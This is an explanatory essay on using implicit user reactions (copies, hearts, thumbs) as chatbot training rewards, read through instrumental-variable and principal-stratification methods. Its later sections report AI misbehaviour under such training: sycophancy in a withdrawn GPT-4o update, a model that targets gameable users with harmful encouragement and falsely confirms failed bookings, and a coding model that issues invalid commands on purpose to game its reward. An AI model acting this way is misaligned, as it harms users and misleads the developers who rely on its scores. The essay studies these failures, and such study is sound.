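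*A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) notes that researchers who run this check usually choose the groups ad hoc. It recommends software that uses machine learning to search for groups where a reversal is likely.

The check still misses contrarian reactors in any group where quality-tracking reactors outnumber them. Dividing users into smaller groups reveals more contrarian reactors only if the recorded features help separate the two kinds of user.

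After finding a reversal, a developer can fall back on the weaker assumption that no group contains both contrarian and quality-tracking reactors. Contrarian reactors would then appear only among people who ask for jokes, and quality-tracking reactors only among everyone else. Słoczyński and colleagues show how much the choice of assumption can matter, using data on bail judges, whose leniency affects whether defendants wait for trial in jail. The standard estimate is that pretrial detention adds about 666 days to a defendant's time in prison. Monotonicity probably fails there, and methods that need only the weaker assumption give estimates of 51 to 56 days, which are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

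### Testing monotonicity and exclusion together

Monotonicity (an invitation stops nobody from rating) and exclusion (it changes nobody's rating) imply more together than either does alone. If both hold, everyone who would rate positively without an invitation would also do so with one, and the same is true of negative ratings. Inviting users therefore can't lower the share who leave a positive rating or the share who leave a negative one.

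In the earlier example, positive ratings rose from 4 to 14 per cent of users and negative ratings from 1 to 11 per cent, so the data pass the test. They would fail if only 3 per cent of invited users had rated positively, because the invitation would then have stopped at least 1 per cent of users from rating or turned their ratings negative. With 1,000 users in each group, a fall from 40 positive ratings to 30 could easily be chance, but with 10,000 in each group, a fall from 400 to 300 would be strong evidence that the invitation had this effect.

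Balke and Pearl derived inequalities of this kind in 1997. According to Słoczyński and colleagues, Kitagawa turned them into a statistical test in 2015 and proved that the assumptions imply no stronger conditions on the data. Słoczyński and colleagues illustrate the inequalities with Oregon's 2008 lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. If the assumptions hold, the share of people who enrol and see a doctor more than twice in six months must be at least as large among winners as among losers. The share who don't enrol and never see a doctor must be at least as large among losers as among winners. The second check can't be applied to ratings, because nobody records the opinions of users who don't rate.

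More detailed ratings make the test stricter. Suppose 3 per cent of uninvited users give five stars and 1 per cent give four, while 2 per cent of invited users give five stars and 12 per cent give four. If the developer counts both ratings as positive, the positive share rises from 4 to 14 per cent and the data pass the test. But the five-star share falls from 3 to 2 per cent, which violates the assumptions.

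Using several strengths of invitation also helps to test the assumptions. *Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (2018) gives inequalities that must hold between each level and the next. If 4 per cent of users rate positively without an invitation, 14 per cent with a small banner and 12 per cent with a pop-up window, either the pop-up puts off some people who would have answered the banner, or it changes their ratings.

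Exclusion is very hard to refute without monotonicity. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) gives the condition that can still be tested. For ratings, the share of users who rate positively without an invitation plus the share who rate negatively with one can't exceed 100 per cent, because nobody belongs to both groups if the invitation changes no ratings. In the example the sum is 4 + 11 = 15 per cent, and ratings are so rare that the condition could hardly ever fail.

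A failed joint test does not always show which assumption is wrong. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Miranda, 2026) separates the conditions that concern only who takes the treatment from those that also involve the outcome. If fewer people rate when invited, monotonicity is false, whatever their ratings are. If the invitation raises the share of users who rate from 5 to 25 per cent but lowers the share who rate positively from 4 to 3 per cent, the totals can't show which assumption failed. The invitation may have annoyed satisfied users into rating negatively, which breaks exclusion, or into not rating, which breaks monotonicity.

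Large violations can also pass the test. In the original example, the invitation might have turned all 40 positive volunteers negative. The 140 positive ratings in the invited group would then all come from people who rate only when invited. An invitation that attracts more new ratings can hide more such changes, and Słoczyński and colleagues warn that passing is especially uninformative when the instrument strongly affects participation. If everyone rated when invited and nobody did otherwise, the data would always pass. The test also can't detect people who rate positively out of politeness, because the log doesn't record what they really think.

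### Comparing copying rates across layouts

In the earlier example with two page layouts, users copied answer A at rates of 0.40 and 0.20 and answer B at rates of 0.10 and 0.05. If each rate is a preference that depends only on the answer times a readiness that depends only on the layout, then

0.40 × 0.05 = 0.20 × 0.10,

because both sides equal s(A) × s(B) × t₁ × t₂. Two answers and two layouts are enough to check this.

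If B's rate under layout 2 were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the products would be 0.032 and 0.020. The layout would halve copying of A but reduce copying of B by only a fifth. With 1,000 users for each rate, chance would produce a mismatch this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

The mismatch refutes the model but has several possible explanations. The hidden copy button in layout 2 may discourage people less when they want a text like B, or the layout may change how much they like the answers. The mismatch could also come from always-reactors, who copy anything under either layout. If they make up 6.7 per cent of users, subtracting them leaves rates of 33.3 and 13.3 per cent for A and 3.3 and 1.3 per cent for B, so layout 2 reduces both by a factor of 2.5. A would then satisfy ten times as many of the remaining users as B.

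The check cannot detect differences in readiness that are the same under both layouts. For example, the earlier factual answer and conversational reply pass it exactly, because the second layout halved the copying rate for each.

### Why one log cannot test independence

Wang and colleagues assume that satisfaction and readiness to copy are independent for a given question and answer. A log without different layouts or ratings has only one copying rate for each answer, and many relationships between the two can produce the same rate:

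| Relationship | Satisfied | Ready to copy | Both, so they copy | Both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Satisfied users are readier | 40% | 40% | 30% | 16% |
| Satisfied users are less ready | 60% | 60% | 30% | 36% |

Copying rates cannot refute the assumption that readiness to copy is independent of satisfaction. Any log fits the naive model, in which every user is ready to copy, and readiness that is the same for every user is independent of satisfaction.

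That explanation also shows why the log can't refute the assumption that nobody copies an answer they dislike. Ratings from a random sample of users could. If they showed that only 20 per cent of users were satisfied with an answer that 30 per cent copied, at least a third of the copies would have come from dissatisfied users.

Even perfect ratings would not test independence, because we can't observe a dissatisfied user's readiness. Readiness is whether the user would have copied an answer they liked, and a dissatisfied user didn't see such an answer.

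### Assumptions about two answers at once

Bornkamp and colleagues call assumptions that link a person's outcomes under two treatments "across-worlds" assumptions. A researcher could verify one directly only by observing the same person in two parallel worlds, one for each treatment. Monotonicity is such an assumption, but it has consequences that data can contradict. Independence between the reactions to the better and the worse answer has no such consequences, because any two copying rates are compatible with it.

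Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) make a similar assumption in *Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification*, which studies how Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, affects earnings. They assume that, after training, people who would have had a job anyway earn as much on average as people who have one only because of the training. Nobody can check this by comparing the two groups, because the data don't show which trained workers would otherwise have been unemployed.

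Ding and Lu point out that two such assumptions, principal ignorability and exclusion, together have a testable implication. Suppose the developer records whether users return the next day. If monotonicity holds, people who don't copy the better answer are all never-reactors, while those who don't copy the worse answer are a mixture of never-reactors and quality-tracking reactors. Under principal ignorability, the two groups in this mixture return equally often. Under exclusion, the answer doesn't affect whether never-reactors return, so both sets of non-copiers must have the same return rate. If 40 per cent return after the better answer and 30 per cent after the worse one, at least one of the assumptions is false, but the data don't show which.

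In *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, Janvin, Young and colleagues (2023) prefer questions whose assumptions a future experiment could test. In their example, intensive blood-pressure treatment led to more kidney injuries but fewer deaths. The extra injuries might have occurred only because patients lived longer. Some researchers would separate the effect on the kidneys from the effect on survival by studying the patients who would survive under either treatment, but Janvin and colleagues object that this requires assumptions no real experiment could refute. They instead imagine dividing the treatment into a part that acts on the kidneys and a part that does everything else. If drug developers produced these parts, a trial could give patients either one alone and compare the results with those of the original treatment. A chatbot developer can already do something similar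 by varying an answer's length and quality separately.

Showing the same user both answers seems to reveal both reactions directly. In *Hard, harder, hardest*, Wolfson and Henn (2014) discuss medical trials that give each patient one treatment and then the other, with a pause for the first to wear off. They also describe a vaccine trial design that gives the real vaccine at the end to placebo recipients who stayed uninfected. Researchers then use their immune response in place of the one they would have had at the start. This substitution requires "time constancy", meaning that the process behind the response has not changed in the meantime.

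A developer could use this design. In the example, 880 of the 1,000 users who saw the worse answer did not copy it. Suppose these 880 users later see the better answer and 220 copy it. If the first answer did not affect their reaction to the second, 22 per cent of all cases are quality-tracking reactors. The two copying rates then imply 8 per cent always-reactors and 4 per cent contrarian reactors. Under monotonicity, 180 users would have copied the better answer instead of 220, so the result would count against either monotonicity or time constancy.

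The developer can partly check time constancy by showing the better answer to the other 120 users as well. Without any carry-over, 30 per cent of the whole group should copy it, the same as when it comes first. A different rate refutes time constancy, but a rate of 30 per cent doesn't establish it, because the first answer may have made some people more willing to copy and others less.

Showing the answers side by side avoids the delay but changes what the user notices. Someone reading a fluent translation may miss a wrong date, then spot it at once when a second translation gives a different date. Their choice shows which translation they prefer after comparing them, but not whether they would have copied the wrong one if they had seen it alone.

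### Easier and harder cases

Wolfson and Henn use the assumptions a problem requires as a rough measure of its difficulty. They study surrogate endpoints, early measurements that researchers hope will predict a treatment's effect on a later outcome. An example is the immune response a few weeks after vaccination. Three assumptions simplify the analysis:

- Researchers can measure the early result for everyone, which fails if some patients die or become infected first.
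- The early result is the same for everyone in the control group.
- The treatment changes results in only one direction.

They compare four situations:

| Treatment | Early result exists for everyone | Same result for all controls | Effect in one direction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV vaccine | partly | yes | plausible | low to moderate |
| Influenza vaccine | mostly | no | plausible | moderate |
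| Surgery for heart failure | yes | no | unlikely | moderate to high |
| Drug for cardiovascular disease | doubtful | no | doubtful | high |

In an HIV vaccine trial, healthy volunteers who receive a placebo have no immune response to HIV, so all the controls have the same baseline. Most people have had influenza, so their immune responses to it vary even without the vaccine. Trials of surgery for heart failure have a further problem, because the operation itself can kill patients or send them back to hospital. Cardiovascular drug trials often compare two active drugs, either of which could be better for a particular patient.

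The same assumptions distinguish easy and hard cases for chatbots. Strong monotonicity, which corresponds to identical results among controls, is plausible if the worse answer is a formula that visibly fails. If some people copy the broken formula anyway, the developer needs ordinary monotonicity. Neither version is plausible when the reaction is staying in a conversation. Wolfson and Henn advise researchers whose problem violates many of the assumptions to rely on other evidence, such as laboratory experiments. A developer in that position might ask users directly.

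### Varying the share of contrarian reactors

When data can't settle an assumption, a sensitivity analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on it. Ding and Lu do this for monotonicity with the ratio ξ of contrarian to quality-tracking reactors. For a given ξ, the share of quality-tracking reactors is

q = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − ξ),

and the other shares follow from the copying rates. The data also set a maximum for ξ, which is 0.4 for rates of 30 and 12 per cent.

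| ξ | Quality-tracking | Contrarian | Copies of the better answer from quality-tracking reactors | Copies of the worse answer from always-reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 2% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 6% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 12% | 100% | 0% |

In every row, most copies of the better answer depend on its quality. But if contrarian reactors make up 6 per cent of cases or more, or one for every four quality-tracking reactors, it no longer holds that most copies of the worse answer came from habit. A developer who reports this threshold lets readers judge whether that many people would copy an answer because it was bad.

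Similarly, some people might rate only if *not* invited. If the invitation may put off any number of the 50 volunteers but doesn't change the ratings of the rest (the exclusion assumption), between 48 and 58 per cent of the people who rate only when invited are satisfied. The earlier range, which allowed the invitation to change the volunteers' ratings, was wider, at 45 to 70 per cent. In this example, the developer should therefore worry more about the wording of the invitation than about the people it drives away.

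Noack (2021), in *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption*, varies both the share of defiers and the difference between the treatment's effects on compliers and defiers. If this difference is at most δ, the effect for compliers lies within

δ × defiers/(compliers − defiers)

of the standard estimate. In the earlier drug example, the offer raised the share of patients taking the drug by 20 percentage points, and the estimated effect on recovery was 50 points. If 10 per cent of patients are defiers, 30 per cent are compliers, and the formula gives a margin of δ/2. The drug could then be useless for compliers only if the two effects differed by at least 100 points.

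Other conclusions are more fragile. Noack reanalysed a study by Angrist and Evans of how a third child affects mothers' employment. The original study relies on parents being more likely to have a third child if their first two are the same sex. Parents who want at least two boys could be defiers, since they might stop after two boys but try again after a boy and a girl. Noack found that even the conclusion about the effect's direction depends on fairly strong assumptions about how many defiers there are or how much they differ from compliers. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence*, Picchetti (2026) also allowed the instrument to be slightly non-random, and found that the study's conclusion holds only if the violations are very small.

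In the siponimod trial, by contrast, Magnusson and colleagues found that monotonicity made little difference. They estimated the drug's effect on disability in patients who would have no relapse with or without it. Under monotonicity, the estimated reduction in risk was about 15 to 20 per cent in this group, which contained at least four fifths of all patients. The estimates shifted only slightly when they allowed the drug to cause relapses in some patients, first in a small group and then in a group of any size. Even under monotonicity, the estimates were uncertain. At some time points, the probability that the drug helped these patients at all was only about 70 to 75 per cent.

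## What happens when a model is trained on the estimated preference

These estimates describe reactions to answers that a chatbot has already given. Training the chatbot with the estimates as a reward changes its answers. The new answers may attract more reactions without being better, in ways that the old log could not show.

### Two ways to get more copies

The earlier conversational reply satisfies 60 per cent of users, and 5 per cent of those users copy it, so its copying rate is 3 per cent. Suppose training could lead the chatbot to give either of two new versions of this reply. Version A has better content, while version B has the old content plus the line "You may want to save this somewhere".

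| | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who copy | Copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reply | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Version A | 72% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Version B | 60% | 6% | 3.6% |

A reward model that predicts copying gives A and B the same score. So does an ImplicitRM model whose two networks give equal estimates, because each estimate is then 19 per cent for both versions, the square root of their shared copying rate. The copying rate is preference times readiness, so raising either factor by a fifth raises the rate by a fifth.

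Readiness, the share of satisfied users who copy a reply, also has more room to grow than satisfaction does. If readiness stays at 5 per cent, a reply that satisfies everybody gets a copying rate of only 5 per cent. A reply that includes a plea to copy it might satisfy just 50 per cent of users but persuade 12 per cent of those to copy it, for a higher rate of 6 per cent. This problem is worst for reactions that satisfied users rarely give, such as hearts.

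Knowing satisfied users' true readiness to copy before training does not solve the problem, because a new version of the model can change that readiness. Suppose a survey has shown that 5 per cent of satisfied users copy conversational replies. If the developer divides version B's copying rate by this figure, B appears to satisfy 72 per cent of users, the same as A. This estimate is too high, because the 5 per cent figure was correct for replies without the extra line, and B raised readiness to 6 per cent.

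### Groups that change with the answers

A user's principal stratum depends on the pair of answers being compared, and training changes those answers. In the original example, the copying rates were 30 and 12 per cent, so monotonicity implied that 60 per cent of the copies of the better answer depended on its quality. Suppose training teaches the chatbot to present every answer as a block of text ready to paste, and the rates rise to 45 and 33 per cent. Always-reactors now make up 33 per cent of cases and quality-tracking reactors 12 per cent, so only 27 per cent of the copies of the better answer (12 in 45) depend on its quality. A developer who still uses the 60 per cent figure will greatly overestimate this share.

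A reward model can quickly go out of date, as one for Meta's chatbot characters did. Nie and colleagues trained it on annotators' comparisons collected up to September 2024. It predicted 61 per cent of annotators' choices while chatting with the characters in that batch, but only 50 to 51 per cent in the October to December batches, no better than guessing. A model also trained on the December batch predicted 67 per cent of the choices in it. Both the chatbot and the conversations changed over these months, so training may not explain the whole drop.

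They also saw a reward model's score rise as the product got worse. The reward model usually preferred a new version's answers to the old version's in 50 to 65 per cent of comparisons. For the twelfth version, the figure was 70.7 per cent on user traffic but 43.7 per cent on internal traffic. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats an unusually high win rate as a warning and tries to keep it below 65 per cent.

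### What Meta gained by training on hearts

Han and colleagues chose the heart as their training signal because it was clearly positive, common enough at Meta's scale and related to whether users came back. They compared new users' reactions on the first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of messages sent. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds.

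This relationship is weak support for training on hearts. It may not be causal, since people who like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. Ten percentage points is also far larger than the change in the live test, where the most successful version raised the rate of hearts from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the same relationship would predict that this change increases the odds of returning by only about 0.02 per cent.

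Han and colleagues gave the heart score a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
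| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The increase of 28 per cent is too large to be chance, but the smaller one is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 per cent. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although Meta randomised users, who could each send many messages.

Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, a user says hello and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart in the training data, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye.

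These farewells explain little of the gain, however. Their share rose by about 2 percentage points. If each still attracted hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by about 2 per cent, but it rose by 28 per cent. The most visible other change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may really have found cheerful answers better. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the helpfulness score, from a model trained on annotators' judgements, fell by 16 per cent at the higher weight.

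The farewells violate the exclusion assumption. ImplicitRM's readiness network could in principle learn their effect, but if a farewell doubles the rate of hearts, a developer can't tell from the log whether it doubled readiness or satisfaction. The developer could measure the effect directly by showing the same answer with and without a farewell.

Wang and colleagues reported higher safety scores for ImplicitRM, but their simulation didn't test for this problem because no answer in it could attract copies this way.

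### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In a short post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

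A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This was an early assessment without figures, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings.

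OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a randomised test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

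If the better answer is the more honest one, a user who gives a thumbs-up only to the flattering answer is a contrarian reactor, and monotonicity fails. The developer could find such users by looking for reversals within groups only if they already knew which answer was more honest, and they can't learn that from the thumbs.

ImplicitRM would probably have missed the problem, because the users may well have been satisfied. Correcting for their readiness to click would then give a more accurate estimate of how much they enjoyed the flattery, and training on that estimate would produce more flattery.

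### Learning which users to influence

A chatbot can also learn to give different answers to different people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, who rated its messages. The program converted especially good ratings to thumbs-up and especially bad ones to thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on this feedback and started the next round with the new version.

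There were four kinds of conversation:

- Users in a therapy-like chat described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and liked answers that encouraged it.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
- Users asked political questions and liked answers that agreed with them.

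The original chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and leaving out the dangers of smoking. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy-like chats into "gameable" users, who reward such encouragement, and others, who reward sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background usually implied that a gameable user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when it did not.

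A calculation shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90 per cent of gameable users and 10 per cent of other users, while sound advice gets one from 20 per cent of gameable users and 80 per cent of the others.

| What the chatbot does | Share of all users who give a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 78.8% |
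| Encourages only gameable users | 80.2% |

If the chatbot can tell the users apart, targeting scores highest no matter how small the share of gameable users is. In a live test, a developer would see a 1.4-percentage-point improvement and might well release the new version.

At least 70 per cent of the gameable users in this example are contrarian reactors, because gameable users' approval rate is 70 percentage points higher for the harmful answer than for sound advice. But across all users, sound advice gets 78.8 per cent approval and the harmful answer only 11.6 per cent, so the overall rates are consistent with monotonicity. A check for reversals within subgroups could find the problem if the developer grouped users by the clues the chatbot had learned to use. ImplicitRM has no such check and would treat the gameable users' approval as evidence that the harmful answers were good.

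The booking conversations violate a different assumption. Users want a booking and approve when they think they have one, so they react to the quality they can see. A false confirmation looks the same as a true one, so no grouping by reactions to visible text can separate the two, but a record of whether the booking went through would. When users ask for advice, the answer can also change what they do next and therefore how satisfied they are later. The preference the reward model is supposed to estimate then depends partly on the chatbot's influence.

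Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in safety training data, which had little effect on the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75 per cent of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Those tests were a poor guide to the harmful behaviour, since a chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity. The second remedy was to use another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

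The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues say that their feedback is not realistic for most people in every setting. The study shows that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful answers, but not how often real users reward such answers.

### Retraining every few hours

In 2026, developers differed on how to train with user reactions. Because of the biases described earlier, Nie and colleagues used predicted reactions only to help choose sample answers, not as a direct reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' responses to its model, Composer, directly into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

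When a model is retrained often, the reactions come from the current model or one very close to it, so estimates have less time to go out of date. In live tests, 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits stayed in users' projects, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Keeping an edit is probably better evidence of quality than copying an answer, since programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work, though they may keep faulty code they haven't checked.

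Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded cases where the model issued an invalid command, such as a faulty request to read a file. The model learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad score. A developer who analyses only the users who reacted introduces the same bias, because there too the model's behaviour affects which cases are counted. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

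In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up predictions, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks, so each one becomes a "bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But that condition is in doubt. Invalid commands and missing edits are easy to count, but flattery is harder to detect because the people it affects may be pleased with it. New logs also don't separate preference from readiness any better than old ones.

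### Ranking and monitoring without training

A developer could avoid some of these problems by using reactions only to compare finished models or to detect faults. The strongest evidence comes from the ten versions of Meta's chatbot mentioned at the start, whose average heart scores closely matched the changes in the rate of hearts. Meta had not trained any of these versions directly on hearts, so they had not learned to exploit the score's errors. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would lower the rate of hearts, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They say that using the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

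Ranking is still a form of selection. Meta's training on hearts worked by repeatedly picking the best of four answers. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and readiness, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The highest-scoring of four answers is then on average 0.73 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and readiness. For the best of 100 answers, both figures are 1.77. Selection therefore increases readiness as much as quality, and it increases readiness more if the answers differ more in readiness than in quality.

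Monitoring works best with a reaction the developer has not used in training. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures in its live tests, but it had also trained the April update on those ratings. The tests were therefore likely to favour whatever the new reward had encouraged.

Thumbs-down clicks can still help a developer find faults. OpenAI says such a click usually means something went wrong, and staff can read those conversations without knowing how common each group of reactors is. They would miss many cases of flattery, though, because a flattered user has little reason to click thumbs-down.

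## Whether the groups exist and whether tracking quality is preferring

A developer has to make two assumptions, both of which can fail. Sorting users into the four groups requires assuming that every user has a definite reaction even to an answer they never saw. Using quality-tracking reactors to learn what people want requires assuming that these users prefer whichever answer the reviewers call better.

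### A user who copies on Monday but not on Tuesday

Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula on Monday, gets a working one and copies it. On Tuesday the same user asks the same question and gets the same answer but doesn't copy it, although nothing relevant seems to have changed. In potential-reaction notation, R(1) was 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. These values are consistent because the two requests count as separate cases, but a user's group may change from one day to the next.

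Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, concedes that membership of a stratum is "vulnerable to unpredictable changes". For example, people who take a drug as instructed during a study may not do so in ordinary life, where they have different incentives. Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants the strata for. Pearl found four uses in the literature:

- classifying cases by how they would respond
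- approximating or bounding a quantity for the whole population
- answering a question that is itself about one stratum, such as a drug's effect on patients who would survive with or without it
- restricting the analysis to effects within strata, whatever the original question was.

He objects only to the last. ImplicitRM classifies cases to calculate a score for each answer, so the method is unaffected if a user changes groups from one day to the next. Such a change would matter to a developer who kept a list of always-reactors and ignored everything they copied from then on.

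Pearl's main example of the use he rejects is the study of direct effects, which don't pass through a given intermediate step. A researcher wants to know how a grandfather's income affects a child's education by routes other than the father's education. An analysis by strata defines this effect only for families where the grandfather's income made no difference to the father's education, and drops the rest. A developer might ask how much a better answer brings users back the next day, apart from its effect on copying. The stratum version covers only always-reactors and never-reactors, because the answer cannot change whether they copy, so it leaves out the quality-tracking reactors. Pearl argues that "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions", and he said that nearly every paper he had read on principal stratification gave him this concern.

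Several statisticians replied. In *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, Joffe (2011) considers the basic insights of principal stratification important, and says researchers should look out for treatment effects that depend on things nobody can observe before choosing the treatment. The Monday user's mood may be one such thing. But he thinks people have often taken these insights too far, and that the usual estimate for patients who would survive either way has little practical value by itself.

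An effect within a stratum is hard to act on because nobody can pick out the stratum's members in advance. *The estimands framework* (2024), a guide to planning drug trials, describes a hypothetical case in which the drug dupilumab has severe side effects that make most patients stop taking it, but improves lung function in the few who can tolerate it. A doctor who prescribes the drug because of the positive effect estimated in that small stratum will mostly harm people outside it. Similarly, a more technical style of answer might help the 18 per cent of users who would copy only the better answer and annoy many of the others. The developer can't release the new style only to those users, particularly if membership of the group changes from day to day.

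Tyler VanderWeele defended specific uses of principal stratification in another commentary of 2011. Dawid and Didelez, otherwise severe critics, cite his commentary in *Imagine a Can Opener* (2012) when they discuss patients who don't take their assigned drug. Doctors can encourage patients to take a drug but can't force them, so the effect on people who respond to encouragement may be of direct interest. Developers, likewise, can invite users to rate answers but can't force them. If an invitation persuades our user on Monday but not on Tuesday, the developer can still ask what opinions the invitation elicits over many days.

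Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011) offer a more modest defence in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*. They discuss a measure, based on strata, of how well an immune response predicts a vaccine's protection. It applies only to one trial, so they don't consider it of ultimate scientific interest, but it helps researchers decide which immune responses to measure in early trials of other vaccines. A developer could similarly use group shares to decide whether copying or hearts are worth recording, without expecting the shares to stay the same.

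### Imagining a can opener

Dawid and Didelez go further than Pearl and argue that in most applications the groups do not exist. Their title comes from an old joke about a mathematician stranded on a desert island with a crate of tinned tuna, who solves the problem by imagining a can opener. They think analysts who adjust for principal strata do something similar. These analysts know how to adjust for characteristics that people have before treatment, such as age, so they postulate another one, the stratum, and adjust for that.

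Anyone can write down a pair R(1) and R(0) for each case, but Dawid and Didelez ask whether the pair corresponds to anything in the world that one could in principle measure beforehand. It does if the user's characteristics and circumstances, together with the answer shown, fully determine whether the user copies. For example, someone who has installed a program that saves every answer to a file is an always-reactor, and a developer could confirm this by inspecting the computer before showing any answer. Without such determinism, they say, it makes no sense to ask which stratum a person belongs to.

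Two characters illustrate the difference. Homo Economicus has coherent preferences and always chooses the best available option. If he copies the formula on Monday and not on Tuesday, something must have changed, and a developer who knew enough about his aims and circumstances could have predicted both reactions. His groups are real, even if they change daily. Homo Psychologicus often reacts differently from how she said she would, and part of her behaviour is random. If she copies the formula on Monday, the question of whether she would have copied a faulty one instead has no answer.

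Real users probably resemble both. Behaviour that looks random can have causes that nobody recorded. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (Small, Tan and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which judges granted about 65 per cent of parole requests right after a food break and almost none right before one. A developer who knew when users last ate might be able to explain some copying that otherwise looks random. But nobody has shown that such details would make every click predictable, and Dawid and Didelez think it odd to base a general theory of causation on the belief that they would.

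The dispute continues. Janvin and colleagues warn that a stratum may be small or may not exist, which leaves its role in decisions unclear. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (2025) calls it a "trick" to postulate a subgroup that would survive under either treatment.

*The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (Lin, 2024) describes a related disagreement among philosophers. Robert Stalnaker accepted the principle that either the user would have copied the other answer or the user would not have, and David Lewis rejected it. If the user would have had a 20 per cent chance of copying, a follower of Lewis would say that neither "the user would have copied" nor "the user would not have copied" is true. Lin compares the usual notation to a game in which nature gives everyone one face-down card for each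 what-if question. The card for the better answer reads either "copies" or "does not copy", and nature turns it over only if the user sees that answer. Lin's alternative replaces each card with a shuffled deck. The Monday user's deck for the better answer might contain equal numbers of both cards, from which nature drew "copies" on Monday and "does not copy" on Tuesday.

### What survives without fixed groups

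Write r₁ for a user's chance of copying the better answer and r₀ for the same user's chance of copying the worse one. The difference r₁ − r₀ shows how much quality changes this user's copying. In a drug trial, Lin calls the corresponding difference a person's "degree of compliance". The copying rates p₁ and p₀ are the averages of r₁ and r₀ over all users, so

p₁ − p₀ = average of (r₁ − r₀).

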